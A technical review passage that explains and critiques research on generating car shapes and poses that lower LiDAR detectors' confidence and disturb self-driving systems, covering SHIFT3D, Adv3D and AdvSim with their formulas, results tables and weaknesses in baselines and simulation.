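SHIFT3D applies the ray formula to a practical problem. Chen and colleagues built it at Cruise, a self-driving car company, to find out how much a change in body shape can lower a detector's confidence that an object is a car. The usual alternative is to wait until a detector misses something and then collect more data like it.

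SHIFT3D inserts a synthetic car into a recorded laser scan and changes the latent code for the car's shape until the detector's score falls. A second version keeps the shape fixed and changes the car's position and orientation. Both versions require access to the detector's weights, which would hinder an outside attacker but not a company testing its own detector.

### Placing a car in a recorded scan

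To insert a car, the program traces the path of each laser pulse as a straight line from the sensor to the recorded point. If the new car blocks the line, the program moves the point to the car's surface. Otherwise the point stays where it was. The car therefore hides the road behind it, while a tree in front of the car keeps its points because those pulses end before they reach the car.

*Supplementary Material for SHIFT3D* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program finds where a LiDAR beam hits the car. The program first ignores every beam that misses a sphere of radius 7 metres around the car. It divides each remaining beam into equal steps of at most 0.1 metres and evaluates the decoder at every step. The first negative value means that the beam has entered the car. The surface must lie between that sample and the one before it, so the program halves this interval 30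 times. This is more than enough, as it narrows the interval to about a ten-billionth of a metre.

The first stage is the weak point. With steps of 0.1 metres, a beam can pass through a door mirror or a thin windscreen frame without any sample landing inside. The steps can also miss the body when a beam only grazes it. On a ball of radius 1 metre, they may miss a beam that spends less than 0.1 metres inside, and for such beams the range changes more than 20 times as fast as the radius. The coarse steps therefore discard many of the grazing beams that would otherwise dominate the gradient, although nothing suggests that the researchers intended this.

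The program also creates no new beams. If a pulse in the original recording never came back, there is no point to move, even if the inserted car would have reflected the pulse. For example, if the sensor is 2 metres above a flat road and the car's roof is 1.5 metres high and 30 metres away, a beam that just clears the roof reaches the ground 120 metres from the sensor, where the echo may be too weak to register. An inserted car on an open road can therefore lack points near its roof that a real car would have. The same car in front of a building has all of these points, because the building reflected the pulses in the original recording.

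Two rules are meant to keep the car in a believable position. It must not overlap other objects, and it must touch the ground. The program checks both by evaluating the car's SDF at the points of the original scan. In the published conference version, Chen and colleagues write that the ground rule requires at least one scan point to have an SDF value above 0.02. Any point more than 2 centimetres outside the car meets this requirement, so a point on a distant lamp post would satisfy it even if the car were hovering in the air. A working rule would require a point with a value below 0.02, meaning one close to the car.

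The overlap rule has a sign error as well. It rejects any position where a scene point has a value below −ε, which makes sense if ε is 0.02, but the researchers give ε as −0.02. As written, the rule forbids any recorded point within 2 centimetres of the car, so the car would have to float. These errors are probably in the text and not in the program, but they leave unclear how firmly the wheels stay on the road when the search changes the underside of a car.

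### The loss and the penalty

A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for the same car and discards the duplicates afterwards. If a search suppressed only the best box, the next best would take its place. The loss in SHIFT3D therefore covers all of them:

L_adv = −Σⱼ IoU(y*, yⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)

Here y* is the true box of the inserted car, yⱼ is a proposed box and pⱼ is its score. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a score of 0.9 contributes 1.84 to the loss. A box with the same score but an IoU of 0.3 contributes 0.69. A box that doesn't touch the car contributes nothing. If the score of the first box falls to 0.5 while its IoU stays at 0.8, its contribution drops to 0.55.

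The program treats the IoU values as fixed weights and sends gradients only through the scores, so the search lowers the detector's confidence in its boxes instead of moving them. Cheng and colleagues later compared this choice with alternatives, using a small mesh object on a car's roof. Against PointPillars, the main detector in the Cruise experiments, fixed weights cut bird's-eye-view average precision by 25.5%, versus 17.7% when gradients also flowed through the boxes. Against PointRCNN, a detector that works directly on points, fixed weights gave no advantage.

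A second term keeps the new code z close to the original code z₀:

L(z) = L_adv(z) + λ|z − z₀|²

The team tried λ values of 0.1, 1 and 10. They used 10 for two of their five cars and 1 for the other three, choosing whichever gave the lowest adversarial loss and preferring the larger value in close cases. The codes moved by about 0.2 on average. At that distance the penalty is 0.4 with λ = 10 and only 0.04 with λ = 1, far less than the 1.84 from a single confident box. The penalty therefore does little to restrain the search for the three cars with λ = 1.

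### Forty steps

A search runs for 40 steps. In each step, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the code, moves the code against the gradient with a learning rate of 0.01, inserts the new shape into the scan and runs the detector on the result. It keeps the shape with the lowest loss among those that pass the placement rules. The rules filter the results but don't contribute to the gradient.

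The gradient takes three backward passes. One through the detector gives ∂L/∂xᵢ, the effect of moving each laser point, and one through the decoder gives the field's gradient ∇g at that point. From these the program computes one number per point:

cᵢ = (eᵢ·∂L/∂xᵢ) / (eᵢ·∇g)

where eᵢ is the direction of the beam. It then holds these numbers constant and differentiates −Σᵢ cᵢ g(z, xᵢ) with respect to z in a third backward pass. The result is exactly the ray formula, summed over all points on the car.

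The scores at five successive stages of a search were 0.82, 0.60, 0.43, 0.35 and 0.03 for one car, and 0.58, 0.42, 0.35, 0.17 and 0.00 for another. The researchers see the gradual decline as an advantage because each search yields a series of increasingly difficult cars instead of a single failure.

### Moving the car instead of reshaping it

The pose search changes six numbers: three for the car's position and three for its yaw, pitch and roll, the rotations about its vertical, sideways and lengthwise axes. The decoder knows the car only in the car's own coordinates, so the program converts each beam to those coordinates. Moving the car then amounts to moving the sensor around a car that stands still. With θ for the pose and the same notation as in the ray formula, a laser point x = s + k e changes by

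dx/dθ = ds/dθ + k de/dθ + (dk/dθ) e

The first two terms describe how the beam itself moves, and the third describes how the point of impact slides along it.

The search uses fixed limits on the pose instead of a penalty, and the program moves the pose back inside them after every step. The car may move up to 4 metres horizontally and turn freely about its vertical axis, but it can pitch or roll by no more than 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. The true box moves with the car.

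In the difficult poses, the car is often close to or partly behind trees, bushes, fences or other vehicles. Drivers see such cars every day, so these failures don't depend on whether a decoder produces realistic bodies. They are also less surprising, because a partly hidden car is harder for any detector to find.

### Five cars in 500 scenes

The decoder is a DeepSDF network with 256-number codes, trained on the cars in ShapeNet. The team picked a coupe, a sports car, an SUV, a convertible and a beach wagon (estate car) from this set and scaled each by hand to a realistic size. They placed each car in 500 scenes from the part of the Waymo Open Dataset not used to train the detectors, at a distance of 15 to 50 metres and a random heading. They set the lower limit partly to save memory, because a nearby car collects many laser points. They did not enforce traffic rules, so a car could stand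 across a lane.

A car also needed at least 300 laser points on it to count. The results therefore apply to well-scanned cars, not to distant ones with a handful of points, on which detectors already do worst.

The main detector is PointPillars, from 2019, and the second is SST, a transformer network from 2022 that keeps its grid at full resolution throughout. On the easier of the two test levels for ordinary Waymo data, with boxes compared from above, PointPillars reached an average precision of 82.3 and SST reached 90.0. Neither detector received the intensity of the laser echoes, although the dataset records it.

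An inserted car counts as detected if the detector returns a box whose score is above a threshold and whose centre is less than 5 metres from the car's centre. If several boxes qualify, the researchers use the one with the highest score. They raise the threshold from 0 to 1, plot the share of cars detected at each value, and report the area under this curve.

The area under the threshold-recall curve is the average score over all cars, with zero for cars that have no box. A car with a score of 0.7 counts as detected at every threshold from 0 to 0.7, so it adds 0.7 to the total, which is then divided by the number of cars. An area of 0.46 may mean that the detector gave every car 0.46, or that it gave half of them 0.92 and missed the rest. If the vehicle uses a threshold of 0.3, the first detector would miss no cars and the second would miss half.

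The 5-metre limit is generous enough that the detector's box for a real car parked beside the inserted one can count as a detection of the inserted car. Such cases raise the measured scores and make the search look less effective than it is.

### How far the scores fell

The table gives the average PointPillars scores from Chen and colleagues:

| Car | Original | Random shape | Shape search | Random pose | Pose search |
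|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupe | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.466 | 0.683 | 0.580 |
| Sports car | 0.756 | 0.721 | 0.448 | 0.705 | 0.574 |
| SUV | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.571 |
| Convertible | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.390 | 0.611 | 0.489 |
| Beach wagon | 0.779 | 0.746 | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.648 |

For the random shapes, the program moved each code as far as the shape search had, but in a random direction. Averaged over the five cars, the random shapes lowered the score by 0.04, while the shape search lowered it by 0.29. The pose search lowered it by 0.17, and random poses within the same limits lowered it by 0.06.

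The comparison shows that the gradient carries information about which shapes are harder to detect, but random steps are a weak baseline. In 256 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, so a random step of length 0.2 typically moves only about 0.2/√256, or 0.0125, in the direction that the search found. Almost any method with access to the detector should beat that. Other real cars would be a stronger baseline, since some are surely harder to detect than these five.

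To test robustness, SHIFT3D added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in the final codes, and the average score rose by only 0.003. The paper describes the noise as about 5% of the distance the search had covered, but this compares a single coordinate with the length of a whole vector. The full noise vector has a length of about 0.01 × √256 = 0.16, or 80% of that distance. Only about 0.01 of it lies along the direction of the search, so the noise reverses little of the search's progress. The test shows that the difficult shapes are not isolated points in the latent space. It gives little idea of how accurately a workshop would have to build one, because the paper doesn't convert the noise into millimetres of bodywork.

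### Other places and another detector

Each shape comes from a search in one scene, so it could exploit a peculiarity of that scan. To check this, the researchers placed each car's 500 shapes in ten other scenes at random rotations, and put the original car in the same positions for comparison. They divided the area around the vehicle carrying the LiDAR into 10-by-10-metre squares and averaged the change in score within each. On average, the altered cars scored lower than the originals in every square that contained any. The shape may have made no difference in some individual placements, but the result rules out that the shapes work only in the scenes where the search found them.

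The team also ran the search against SST. The average score fell from 0.786 to 0.512, almost as much as with PointPillars, even though SST is much the better detector on ordinary data. They then gave the shapes and poses found against SST to PointPillars and concluded that both transfer well. The averages over the five cars support this for shapes only:

| PointPillars score | Original | Random | Search against PointPillars | Search against SST |
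|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.457 | 0.552 |
| Pose | 0.745 | 0.686 | 0.572 | 0.677 |

Shapes found by searching against SST lowered PointPillars' score about two thirds as much as shapes found by searching against PointPillars directly. Poses found against SST lowered the score barely more than random poses did, and for the coupe and the beach wagon they lowered it less. This comparison assumes that the starting positions in the two experiments were similarly difficult. If they were, difficult poses are largely specific to one detector, more so than difficult shapes.

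The team tested transfer in only one direction, to PointPillars, the easier target. PointPillars was the most vulnerable of five detectors in the roof-object experiments of Cheng and colleagues. The two detectors at Cruise were also trained on the same data, and neither used intensity as an input, so they may share weaknesses that a detector from another company would not have.

### Low bodies and small windscreens

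Because the changes are visible, a person can look at the shapes and guess what troubles the detector. Chen and colleagues label one example of each car:

| Car | Visible change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUV | smaller windscreen | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Sports car | lower chassis, square front | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Convertible | lower chassis, round front | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Beach wagon | shorter chassis, hatchback | 0.93 | 0.10 |
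| Coupe | shorter chassis, wider | 0.93 | 0.22 |

SHIFT3D concludes that cars with a lower chassis very often fool the detector, and treats such patterns as starting points for improving it. This finding is plausible because a lower car intercepts fewer beams, and its remaining points lie closer to the road, where a detector has to tell them apart from the ground.

The evidence for it is thin, however. Only two of the five examples have a lower chassis, and one of those has a square front while the other has a round one. The examples are also far from typical, with an average score of 0.10 after the search, compared with 0.46 for all the altered cars. The team doesn't report height or length for the full set, or the number of laser points before and after. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the detector misses low cars because they are unfamiliar or because they return fewer points.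 A regression of the score on height and point count over the 2,500 shapes would have answered much of this with almost no extra work.

The claim that the shapes remain realistic also rests on visual inspection. The researchers show 50 randomly chosen shapes and judge most of them recognizable as cars. They do not report a survey of independent viewers or the number of failures.

### Looking for similar cars on real roads

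A weakness matters more if real cars trigger it, so the team fitted latent codes to the scans of 8,000 real vehicles in the Waymo data and looked for the vehicle closest to each generated shape. Because fitting all 256 numbers in a code to a partial scan often produced unrealistic cars, they restricted the fit to the ten directions in which the codes of the training cars vary most, found with principal component analysis. They then replaced each generated car with the closest real one and measured the detector's score for it.

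The real cars scored lower than the original library cars and, for the most part, higher than the generated shapes. In the five examples that Chen and colleagues show, the results were:

| Car | Library car | Generated shape | Closest real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| SUV | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Convertible | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Beach wagon | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
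| Coupe | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

This is the closest the study comes to real roads, and it suggests a good use for the method, since a developer could search an unlabelled archive for cars that resemble a known failure. But the researchers used a loose standard for "similar", accepting a real car if the distance between its code and the generated code was less than the generated code's length. A code of all zeros, which describes no car in particular, is exactly that far from the generated code, so a real car only had to be a closer match than that. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some matches look quite different from the generated shapes. They attribute this to the limited collection of real cars, and point out that shapes without a real counterpart can still reveal weaknesses.

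The experiment also lacks a control group. The real cars were inserted into the scenes as DeepSDF reconstructions from partial scans, while the library cars were clean models. Reconstructions of randomly chosen real cars might also score lower than the library cars, in which case less of the difference would be due to the search. As a more direct check, the detector could have been run on the same real car in its original recording, without reconstruction.

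### How much fine-tuning repairs

If the search finds real weaknesses, training on the generated cars should reduce them. In a pilot study, the team fine-tuned PointPillars for one pass through 2,000 scenes with generated cars, at a low learning rate of 10⁻⁷, and tested it on 500 other scenes. The average score rose from 0.482 to 0.514 on generated cars and from 0.751 to 0.774 on the original library cars. Average precision on ordinary Waymo data barely changed, going from 82.3 to 82.6.

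The generated cars gained 0.032, which is about 12% of the starting gap of 0.269 between them and the library cars. But the library cars also gained 0.023, so the gap only shrank to 0.260, or by about 3%. Most of the improvement is therefore not specific to the difficult shapes. The detector may have become more familiar with inserted cars, or it may have become more confident in general. The ordinary test data cannot rule out the second explanation, because average precision depends on the order of the scores. If all the scores rise together, average precision stays the same but the area under the threshold-recall curve goes up.

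Fine-tuning on the same number of scenes with unaltered library cars would have separated these effects. Running the search again on the fine-tuned detector would also help, since a detector that has learned to recognise one set of difficult cars may be just as easy to fool with a new set. The pilot shows that a small amount of fine-tuning on generated cars does no harm and leaves nearly all of the weakness in place, but it used too little training to show that the weakness is hard to fix.

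### Simulated echoes and real ones

All of these scores come from simulated echoes, because nobody built any of the cars. The simulation assumes that every beam that hits the car returns to the sensor, but real sensors lose some. *LiDARsim* (2020), which describes a simulator based on recorded scans, reports about 10% fewer points in real scans than ray casting predicts. For some vehicles, the simulation gave many more points than the sensor did. Sensors lose beams when the echo is too weak, which depends on the material, the angle and the distance.

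According to *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* (2022), beams that strike glass may produce no echo. SHIFT3D treats the whole car body, windows included, as one solid surface, so the SUV's "smaller windscreen" only changes the shape of that surface in the simulation. On a real car, a smaller windscreen would replace glass that returns few echoes with metal that returns many, which might well make the car easier to detect.

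In *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023) measured how much such simplifications affect a detector. They rebuilt recorded motorway scenes in a simulator, ran the same detector on the real and simulated scans, and treated the boxes from the real scan as correct. Agreement was 0.77 for their basic simulator, on a scale where 1 means identical detections. Deleting the points that the real sensor had lost changed this to 0.75, so that correction alone did not help. When they also moved the remaining points to their true distances, agreement rose to 0.93. In a comparison of car models, agreement was 0.68 with cars from an artist-made library and 0.77 with cars reconstructed from scans.

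These figures don't carry over directly, because SHIFT3D simulates only one car and leaves the rest of the scan real. But that car is the object being scored, and its shape comes from a decoder trained on artist-made models. Experiments by Manivasagam and colleagues suggest that inaccurate geometry is a bigger problem than missing beams, so simulating lost beams would not be enough to make SHIFT3D's scores trustworthy. This kind of simulation is still being developed. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) checks how point density falls with distance, but does not predict how a driving system would perform.

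The missing intensity channel adds to the uncertainty. Paint, glass, tyres and number plates reflect laser light differently, so intensity gives a detector evidence of a car that doesn't depend on the car's shape. A detector that receives intensity might recognise some of the cars that PointPillars missed, but it might also have weaknesses of its own. Cheng and colleagues set intensity to zero in their tests to keep the comparison purely geometric. They note that intensity values vary greatly between sensors and that researchers have paid them little attention.

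### Newer detectors

The Cruise results date from 2023, and detectors have changed since. The nearest later study is *OBJVanish*, from 2025, which concerns pedestrians and generates shapes from text instead of an SDF. *OBJVanish* first altered single pedestrian models in a simulator and tested six detectors on them, most of them newer than PointPillars. It changed the body's structure in two ways, which it calls topology and connectivity. The topology changes cut the detection rate by roughly 40 to 70 percentage points for the two detectors that work directly on points, but by at most 8 for the other four, which divide space into small cubes. The connectivity changes lowered the rates of all six by 6 to 20 points. Adding further objects to the pedestrian lowered all six rates by much more.

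The topology changes had uneven effects, so SHIFT3D's shapes may not carry over well to other detectors. This evidence is indirect because the changes did not come from a gradient search, and a search aimed at one of the newer detectors might well find shapes that it misses. Unlike the Cruise team, the study also tested its objects in front of a real LiDAR, where they often went undetected, though less often as the number of laser beams rose from 32 to 128. In the simulations, distance also affected the results. SHIFT3D's scores come from a single dataset's sensors, so they don't show how a denser scan would change the results.

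## Adv3D, a test of a whole driving system with altered car shapes

If a detector gives a car a low score in one scan, the driving may not be affected. The detector may find the car again a tenth of a second later, and even a lasting miss may not matter if the car is nowhere near the self-driving vehicle's path. To learn whether a car's shape affects the driving, *Adv3D* (Sarva, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from the Canadian self-driving company Waabi, runs the whole driving system: a perception part that finds other vehicles, a prediction part that forecasts their paths, and a planner that decides how to steer and brake. Like SHIFT3D, Adv3D describes cars with SDFs, but it uses no gradients. It tries one shape after another in a simulated drive and keeps the one with the worst result.

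### A car in five numbers

Adv3D's shape space follows *SAMP* (Engelmann, Stückler and Leibe, 2020), a method for reconstructing cars from stereo video. *SAMP* scales CAD models of cars to real size, aligns their centres and headings, and stores each car's signed distances at the points of a 3D grid. Adv3D's grid has 100 points per side, so each car becomes a list of a million numbers.

These lists have a lot in common, which makes them easy to compress with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA computes the average list μ, then finds the direction in which the cars differ most from the average, then the perpendicular direction with the next largest differences, and so on. Adv3D keeps three directions. If they form the columns of a matrix W, a code z of three numbers gives the field

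φ(z) = μ + W z

and a car with the field φ has the code z = Wᵀ(φ − μ). This is a decoder like the one in DeepSDF, except that it is a linear map, so doubling z doubles every deviation from the average car. Marching cubes turns the field into a mesh, and two scale factors adjust the size. The search therefore varies five numbers per shape, where a DeepSDF code has 256.

Sarva and colleagues keep these numbers within the range found among the training cars. This rules out extreme values but permits combinations that no training car has. If the training cars filled an ellipsoid that just fits inside the permitted box, the ellipsoid would take up 52% of the box with three numbers and 16% with five. The rest of the box would hold mixtures such as the length of a small car with the width of a truck. One of the shapes that Sarva and colleagues show is a short, wide truck, which they call uncommon.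 In their reconstructions, Engelmann and colleagues instead add a penalty Σ(zᵢ/σᵢ)², where σᵢ is the typical spread along direction i, so a car that is unusual in every direction at once gets a larger penalty than one that is unusual in a single direction.

### Why the cars must line up

Adding and averaging distance fields only makes sense if the solids overlap. Take the intervals [−1, 1] and [2, 4] on a line. Their signed distance functions are |x| − 1 and |x − 3| − 1, and the mean is

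½(|x| + |x − 3|) − 1

For any x, the distances to 0 and to 3 add up to at least 3, so the mean signed distance is never below 0.5. Every point therefore lies outside, and the average of the two solid objects is empty. *Banach-like metrics and metrics of compact sets* (2007) notes the same defect for shapes in general when they lie far apart.

If the second interval is [0, 2] instead, the mean is zero at −0.5 and 1.5, halfway between the two originals. Averaging therefore works for cars that are in the same place and face the same way. *Variational methods in shape analysis*, which traces PCA on signed distance functions back to work by Leventon and colleagues, calls this alignment a necessary preparation.

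But aligning the centres of two cars doesn't align their parts. If two intervals have the same length and one is shifted from the other by more than that length, averaging their signed distances leaves no interval. For example, a spoiler 5 centimetres thick disappears if it sits 10 centimetres higher on one car than on the other. Thin parts remain only where most cars have them in the same place, so shapes from this space tend to be smooth.

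Wheels are thick enough to survive, but they change shape. Seen from the side, a wheel of radius r around the point a has the field |x − a| − r. If the other car's wheel is centred on b, the average is zero where

|x − a| + |x − b| = 2r

This equation describes an ellipse with foci at a and b. If the wheels have a radius of 33 centimetres and their centres are 30 centimetres apart, the ellipse is 66 centimetres long and 59 centimetres high. Sarva and colleagues report that their search occasionally ends in shapes with artefacts or oblong wheels. Averaging over cars with different wheelbases would produce oblong wheels, and so would scaling a car by different amounts in different directions.

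The average is also no longer a true distance function, as *Subdivision schemes of sets and the approximation of set-valued functions* (2011) points out. In the example with [−1, 1] and [0, 2], the mean at the midpoint of the new interval is −0.5, but the signed distance there should be −1 because the nearest end is one unit away. In three dimensions, the gradient at the surface can also have the wrong length. Where the outward directions of two cars' fields differ by 60 degrees, the gradient of their average has length 0.87 instead of 1. A gradient search in this space would therefore need the version of the normal formula that divides by |∇g|².

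### What counts as a bad drive

Adv3D scores a drive with three kinds of loss, computed from the outputs of the driving system while the simulation runs. In simplified notation, with weights w₁ and w₂, the search looks for the shape that maximises

J = Σₜ ( ℓ_detection + w₁ ℓ_prediction + w₂ ℓ_planning )

where the sum runs over the time steps. Poor detection of the surrounding vehicles raises the first term. Inaccurate forecasts raise the second. A common measure for these is the average displacement error: if a forecast is 1, 2 and 3 metres off at three moments, the error is 2 metres. The third rises with uncomfortable or risky plans.

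Sarva and colleagues compared this combined objective with three others, each aimed at a single part of the system. Each of the three produced objects that were risky only for the part it targeted, while the combined objective degraded every part. The group had seen something similar in the earlier *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), which alters the paths of other vehicles instead of their shapes. There, a search for collisions raised one driving system's collision rate from 8.5% to 30.6%, whereas a search for hard manoeuvres and lane violations raised it only to 9.0%.

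The combined objective also covers failures that a score for the altered car alone would miss. In one of Waabi's examples, the search turned a nearby vehicle into a tiny city car. The new shape changed the simulated laser points enough to disrupt the detection and prediction of a different vehicle, which was behind the self-driving car. The self-driving car then braked hard. SHIFT3D scores only the car it has altered, so it would have recorded nothing unusual unless the small car's own score also fell.

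J is harder to interpret because it combines three kinds of failure into one number. A high J can mean that the system missed a distant car and drove on smoothly, or that it detected everything and braked for no reason. The weights determine which of these the search is steered toward.

### Why the search is black-box

A gradient-based search would have to differentiate J through every stage of the drive. Marching cubes extracts a mesh, the simulator traces laser beams to it, the detector discards duplicate boxes, and many planners pick one path from a list of candidates. Several of these stages make discrete choices. The vehicle then moves, and its new position determines the next scan. The practical reason Sarva and colleagues give for avoiding gradients is that a black-box search can test any driving system, whatever its components.

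The shape space itself would not prevent a white-box version of Adv3D, because the derivative of a grid value with respect to a number in the code is an entry of the matrix W. *DirectShape* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) fitted cars from the same kind of PCA space to stereo images, with exact derivatives all the way from the code to the pixels. To handle a car's outline, it combines the field values at sample points along each camera ray into a number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly as the outline moves. A white-box Adv3D would need a comparable treatment of the laser scans and a driving system that its owner had built to be differentiable.

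### Bayesian optimisation in 100 runs

Each trial in Adv3D is a complete simulated drive, and the search is limited to 100 trials per scenario. That is too few to cover even a five-dimensional space systematically, since a grid with three values per dimension would take 243 runs. Bayesian optimisation makes careful use of the limited trials by fitting a statistical model, which takes little compute, to all results so far and using it to choose the next trial.

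The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar codes give similar results. Suppose y holds the results so far, K the similarities between all pairs of codes tried, and k(z) the similarities between a new code z and each of those. Then the model's estimate m and its uncertainty s for the new code are

m(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

where σ² allows for noise in the results. For a code far from everything tried, k(z) is close to zero, so the estimate falls back to the model's default and the uncertainty is at its largest. Close to earlier trials, the estimate follows their results and the uncertainty is small.

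The program then uses a rule called the acquisition function to choose which code to test next. One common rule picks the code with the highest m + κs. Suppose the model predicts 5 ± 0.5 for one shape and 4 ± 2 for another. With κ = 1, the values are 5.5 and 6, so the program tests the second shape, whose result is more uncertain. Lowering κ to 0.5 changes the values to 5.25 and 5, so it tests the first shape, which has the higher predicted result. After the run, the program adds the result to the model and repeats the procedure.

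In AdvSim, Wang, Pun and their co-authors compared this method with four other black-box searches on the same driving system:

| Search | Simulation runs | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original scenes) | 0 | 8.5% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 28.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 23.3% |
| Natural evolution strategies | 400 | 19.1% |
| Random search | 100 | 14.7% |
| Bandit method with gradient estimates | 100 | 14.6% |

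They attribute the result to the small number of variables and to an objective that doesn't change smoothly, which makes estimated gradients unreliable. Both conditions also hold in Adv3D, where small changes to a car's shape can have no effect until the planner suddenly switches to another path.

Neither condition favours large shape spaces. When a code has 256 or more numbers, almost every new code is far from the 100 already tried, so the Gaussian process can predict little about it. The search method therefore required a small shape space, which lost detail. SHIFT3D could use a larger code because it had the gradient.

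### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the driving system receives recorded sensor data, so its outputs don't affect what it sees next. The tester compares those outputs with what a human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the system's outputs control a simulated vehicle. If the system brakes, the vehicle slows down, and the next scan comes from the new position. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on camera-based driving, considers open-loop tests insufficient. Good open-loop results still don't predict good driving in recent systems. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) finds a large gap between open-loop results and driving performance for planners that generate paths with diffusion or flow matching, which are now the most common type.

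Closed-loop testing takes far more computing time. In AdvSim's open-loop tests, the self-driving car always followed its recorded path, so the program could simulate the background scan once and reuse it for every trial. Its 75 runs took 0.06 GPU hours, or about 3 seconds per run. Adv3D's 100 runs took 19.6 GPU hours, or about 12 minutes per run, in the one scenario for which Sarva and colleagues compared computing time. The ratio of about 250 is only a rough guide because the systems and the length of the simulations differ, but the difference in computing time is why most adversarial work stays with recorded data.

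Sarva and colleagues tested whether having the driving system control the car during the search is worth the extra computation. They ran the search on 100 highway scenarios in two ways, with the same objective. In the open-loop version, the self-driving car followed its recorded path while the search altered the shapes of nearby vehicles. In the closed-loop version, the driving system controlled the car. They then evaluated both sets of shapes in closed loop.

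For one of the two driving systems tested, the closed-loop shapes lowered the detector's average precision from 88.2 to 80.1. With the open-loop shapes, it was 88.3. The closed-loop shapes also raised jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by 21%, from 0.331 to 0.401 m/s³. This jerk was measured on the path the vehicle actually drove, so the perception errors affected the steering and brakes.

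The open-loop search probably failed because its shapes suited one sequence of viewpoints. If a car at motorway speed brakes at 1 m/s² for three seconds, it ends up 4.5 metres behind its recorded position, and the laser beams strike the other vehicle in different places. An open-loop search also doesn't simulate what follows from an error. A shape that causes slight braking may lead to a much worse view a second later, which only a closed-loop search can detect.

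Still, a total lack of effect is surprising, because the SHIFT3D shapes, each found in a single scan, also lowered the average score in other scenes and positions. The results may differ partly because the two studies use different measures. SHIFT3D reports the altered car's score, which can fall far before average precision changes, and Adv3D's average precision includes vehicles that kept their shape. An open-loop search may also have raised J mainly through the planning term, with little effect on detection.

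In the other driving system, even the open-loop shapes raised the executed jerk from 0.315 to 0.424 m/s³, or by 35%. That is a larger relative increase than the closed-loop shapes caused in the system described above. Sarva and colleagues conclude that open-loop attacks do not generalise well once the vehicle can react, which is true of detection in the first system but too strong as a general rule about driving.

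Adv3D's title describes its objects as "safety-critical", but its system-level measures are lateral acceleration and jerk, which describe comfort. A rise in jerk of 0.07 m/s³ averaged over the scenarios could come from a few dangerous brake applications or from slightly rougher driving everywhere. AdvSim reported collisions, and altering the path of a single vehicle raised one system's collision rate from 8.5% to 32.0%, though only in open loop. Changing a car's shape may be less effective than changing its behaviour, since a driver who cuts in creates a real hazard, while an oddly shaped car on an ordinary path is dangerous only if the system misjudges it. Sarva and colleagues name the lack of altered behaviour as their main limitation.

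### Moving vertices instead

To justify restricting the search to the PCA space, Sarva and colleagues also searched in one scenario by moving the vertices of a car's mesh. When each vertex could move by up to 0.2 metres, average precision stayed at 98.7. With a limit of 1 metre it fell to 46.6, slightly below Adv3D's 50.3, but the shapes no longer looked like cars.

They measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q by way of their average M = ½(P + Q):

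JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

To apply the divergence to shapes, one usually samples points on their surfaces, divides space into small cells and uses the share of points in each cell as the distribution. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If no cell contains points from both shapes, it is 1 with logarithms to base 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. With only two cells, if one shape has 50% of its points in each cell and the other has 90% in the first and 10% in the second, the divergence is 0.15 in base 2.

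The mesh with shifts of up to 1 metre had a divergence of 0.796, compared with 0.175 for Adv3D's shape. The scale presumably runs from 0 to 1, since 0.796 is above the maximum possible with natural logarithms. On that scale, 1 would mean a shape with nothing in common with ordinary cars, so the vertex search produced a shape very unlike them, while Adv3D's stayed fairly close.

The measure is crude because it ignores how far apart the cells are. A roof one cell too high counts as much as a roof a metre too high, since neither shares any cells with the normal roof. Details such as a missing door mirror also have little effect on the result, because they affect only a handful of points among thousands. Adv3D can hardly score badly on this measure, because its search space consists of blends of ordinary cars. The comparison confirms that the search space works as its designers intended, but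 a low divergence doesn't prove that someone could build or sell the car.

A bigger problem is that the vertex baseline also used a black-box search, which is much less effective with so many variables. Suppose a car mesh has 1,000 vertices, or 3,000 coordinates. One hundred trials in random directions can explore at most 100 of those 3,000 dimensions, and on average they capture only √(100/3,000), or 18%, of the length of the gradient. In Adv3D's space, six trials are enough to estimate the gradient in all five dimensions. The black-box search's failure to find harmful changes with 0.2-metre shifts therefore does not show that none exist. Gradient-based attacks on meshes, covered in the next section, are a fairer comparison.

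### Trying every vehicle in the library

Sarva and colleagues also tried a simpler method with no search space. In the same scenario, they replaced the altered car with each of 746 existing vehicle models and kept the one with the worst result. Average precision fell to 52.7, compared with 50.3 for Adv3D. Testing all 746 models took 146.6 GPU hours, while Adv3D took 19.6.

Adv3D's search is faster than testing all 746 library vehicles only because it needs fewer runs. Both methods take about 12 GPU minutes per run, so 746 runs take about 7.5 times as long as 100. Testing 100 library vehicles at random would take as long as one Adv3D search, and the most harmful of them would rank, on average, seventh or eighth among all 746. That vehicle might do nearly as much damage as the worst one, depending on how the results are spread. Bayesian optimisation restricted to the codes of real vehicles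 might do better than random sampling. Without such a baseline, it is unclear how much of Adv3D's efficiency depends on inventing new shapes.

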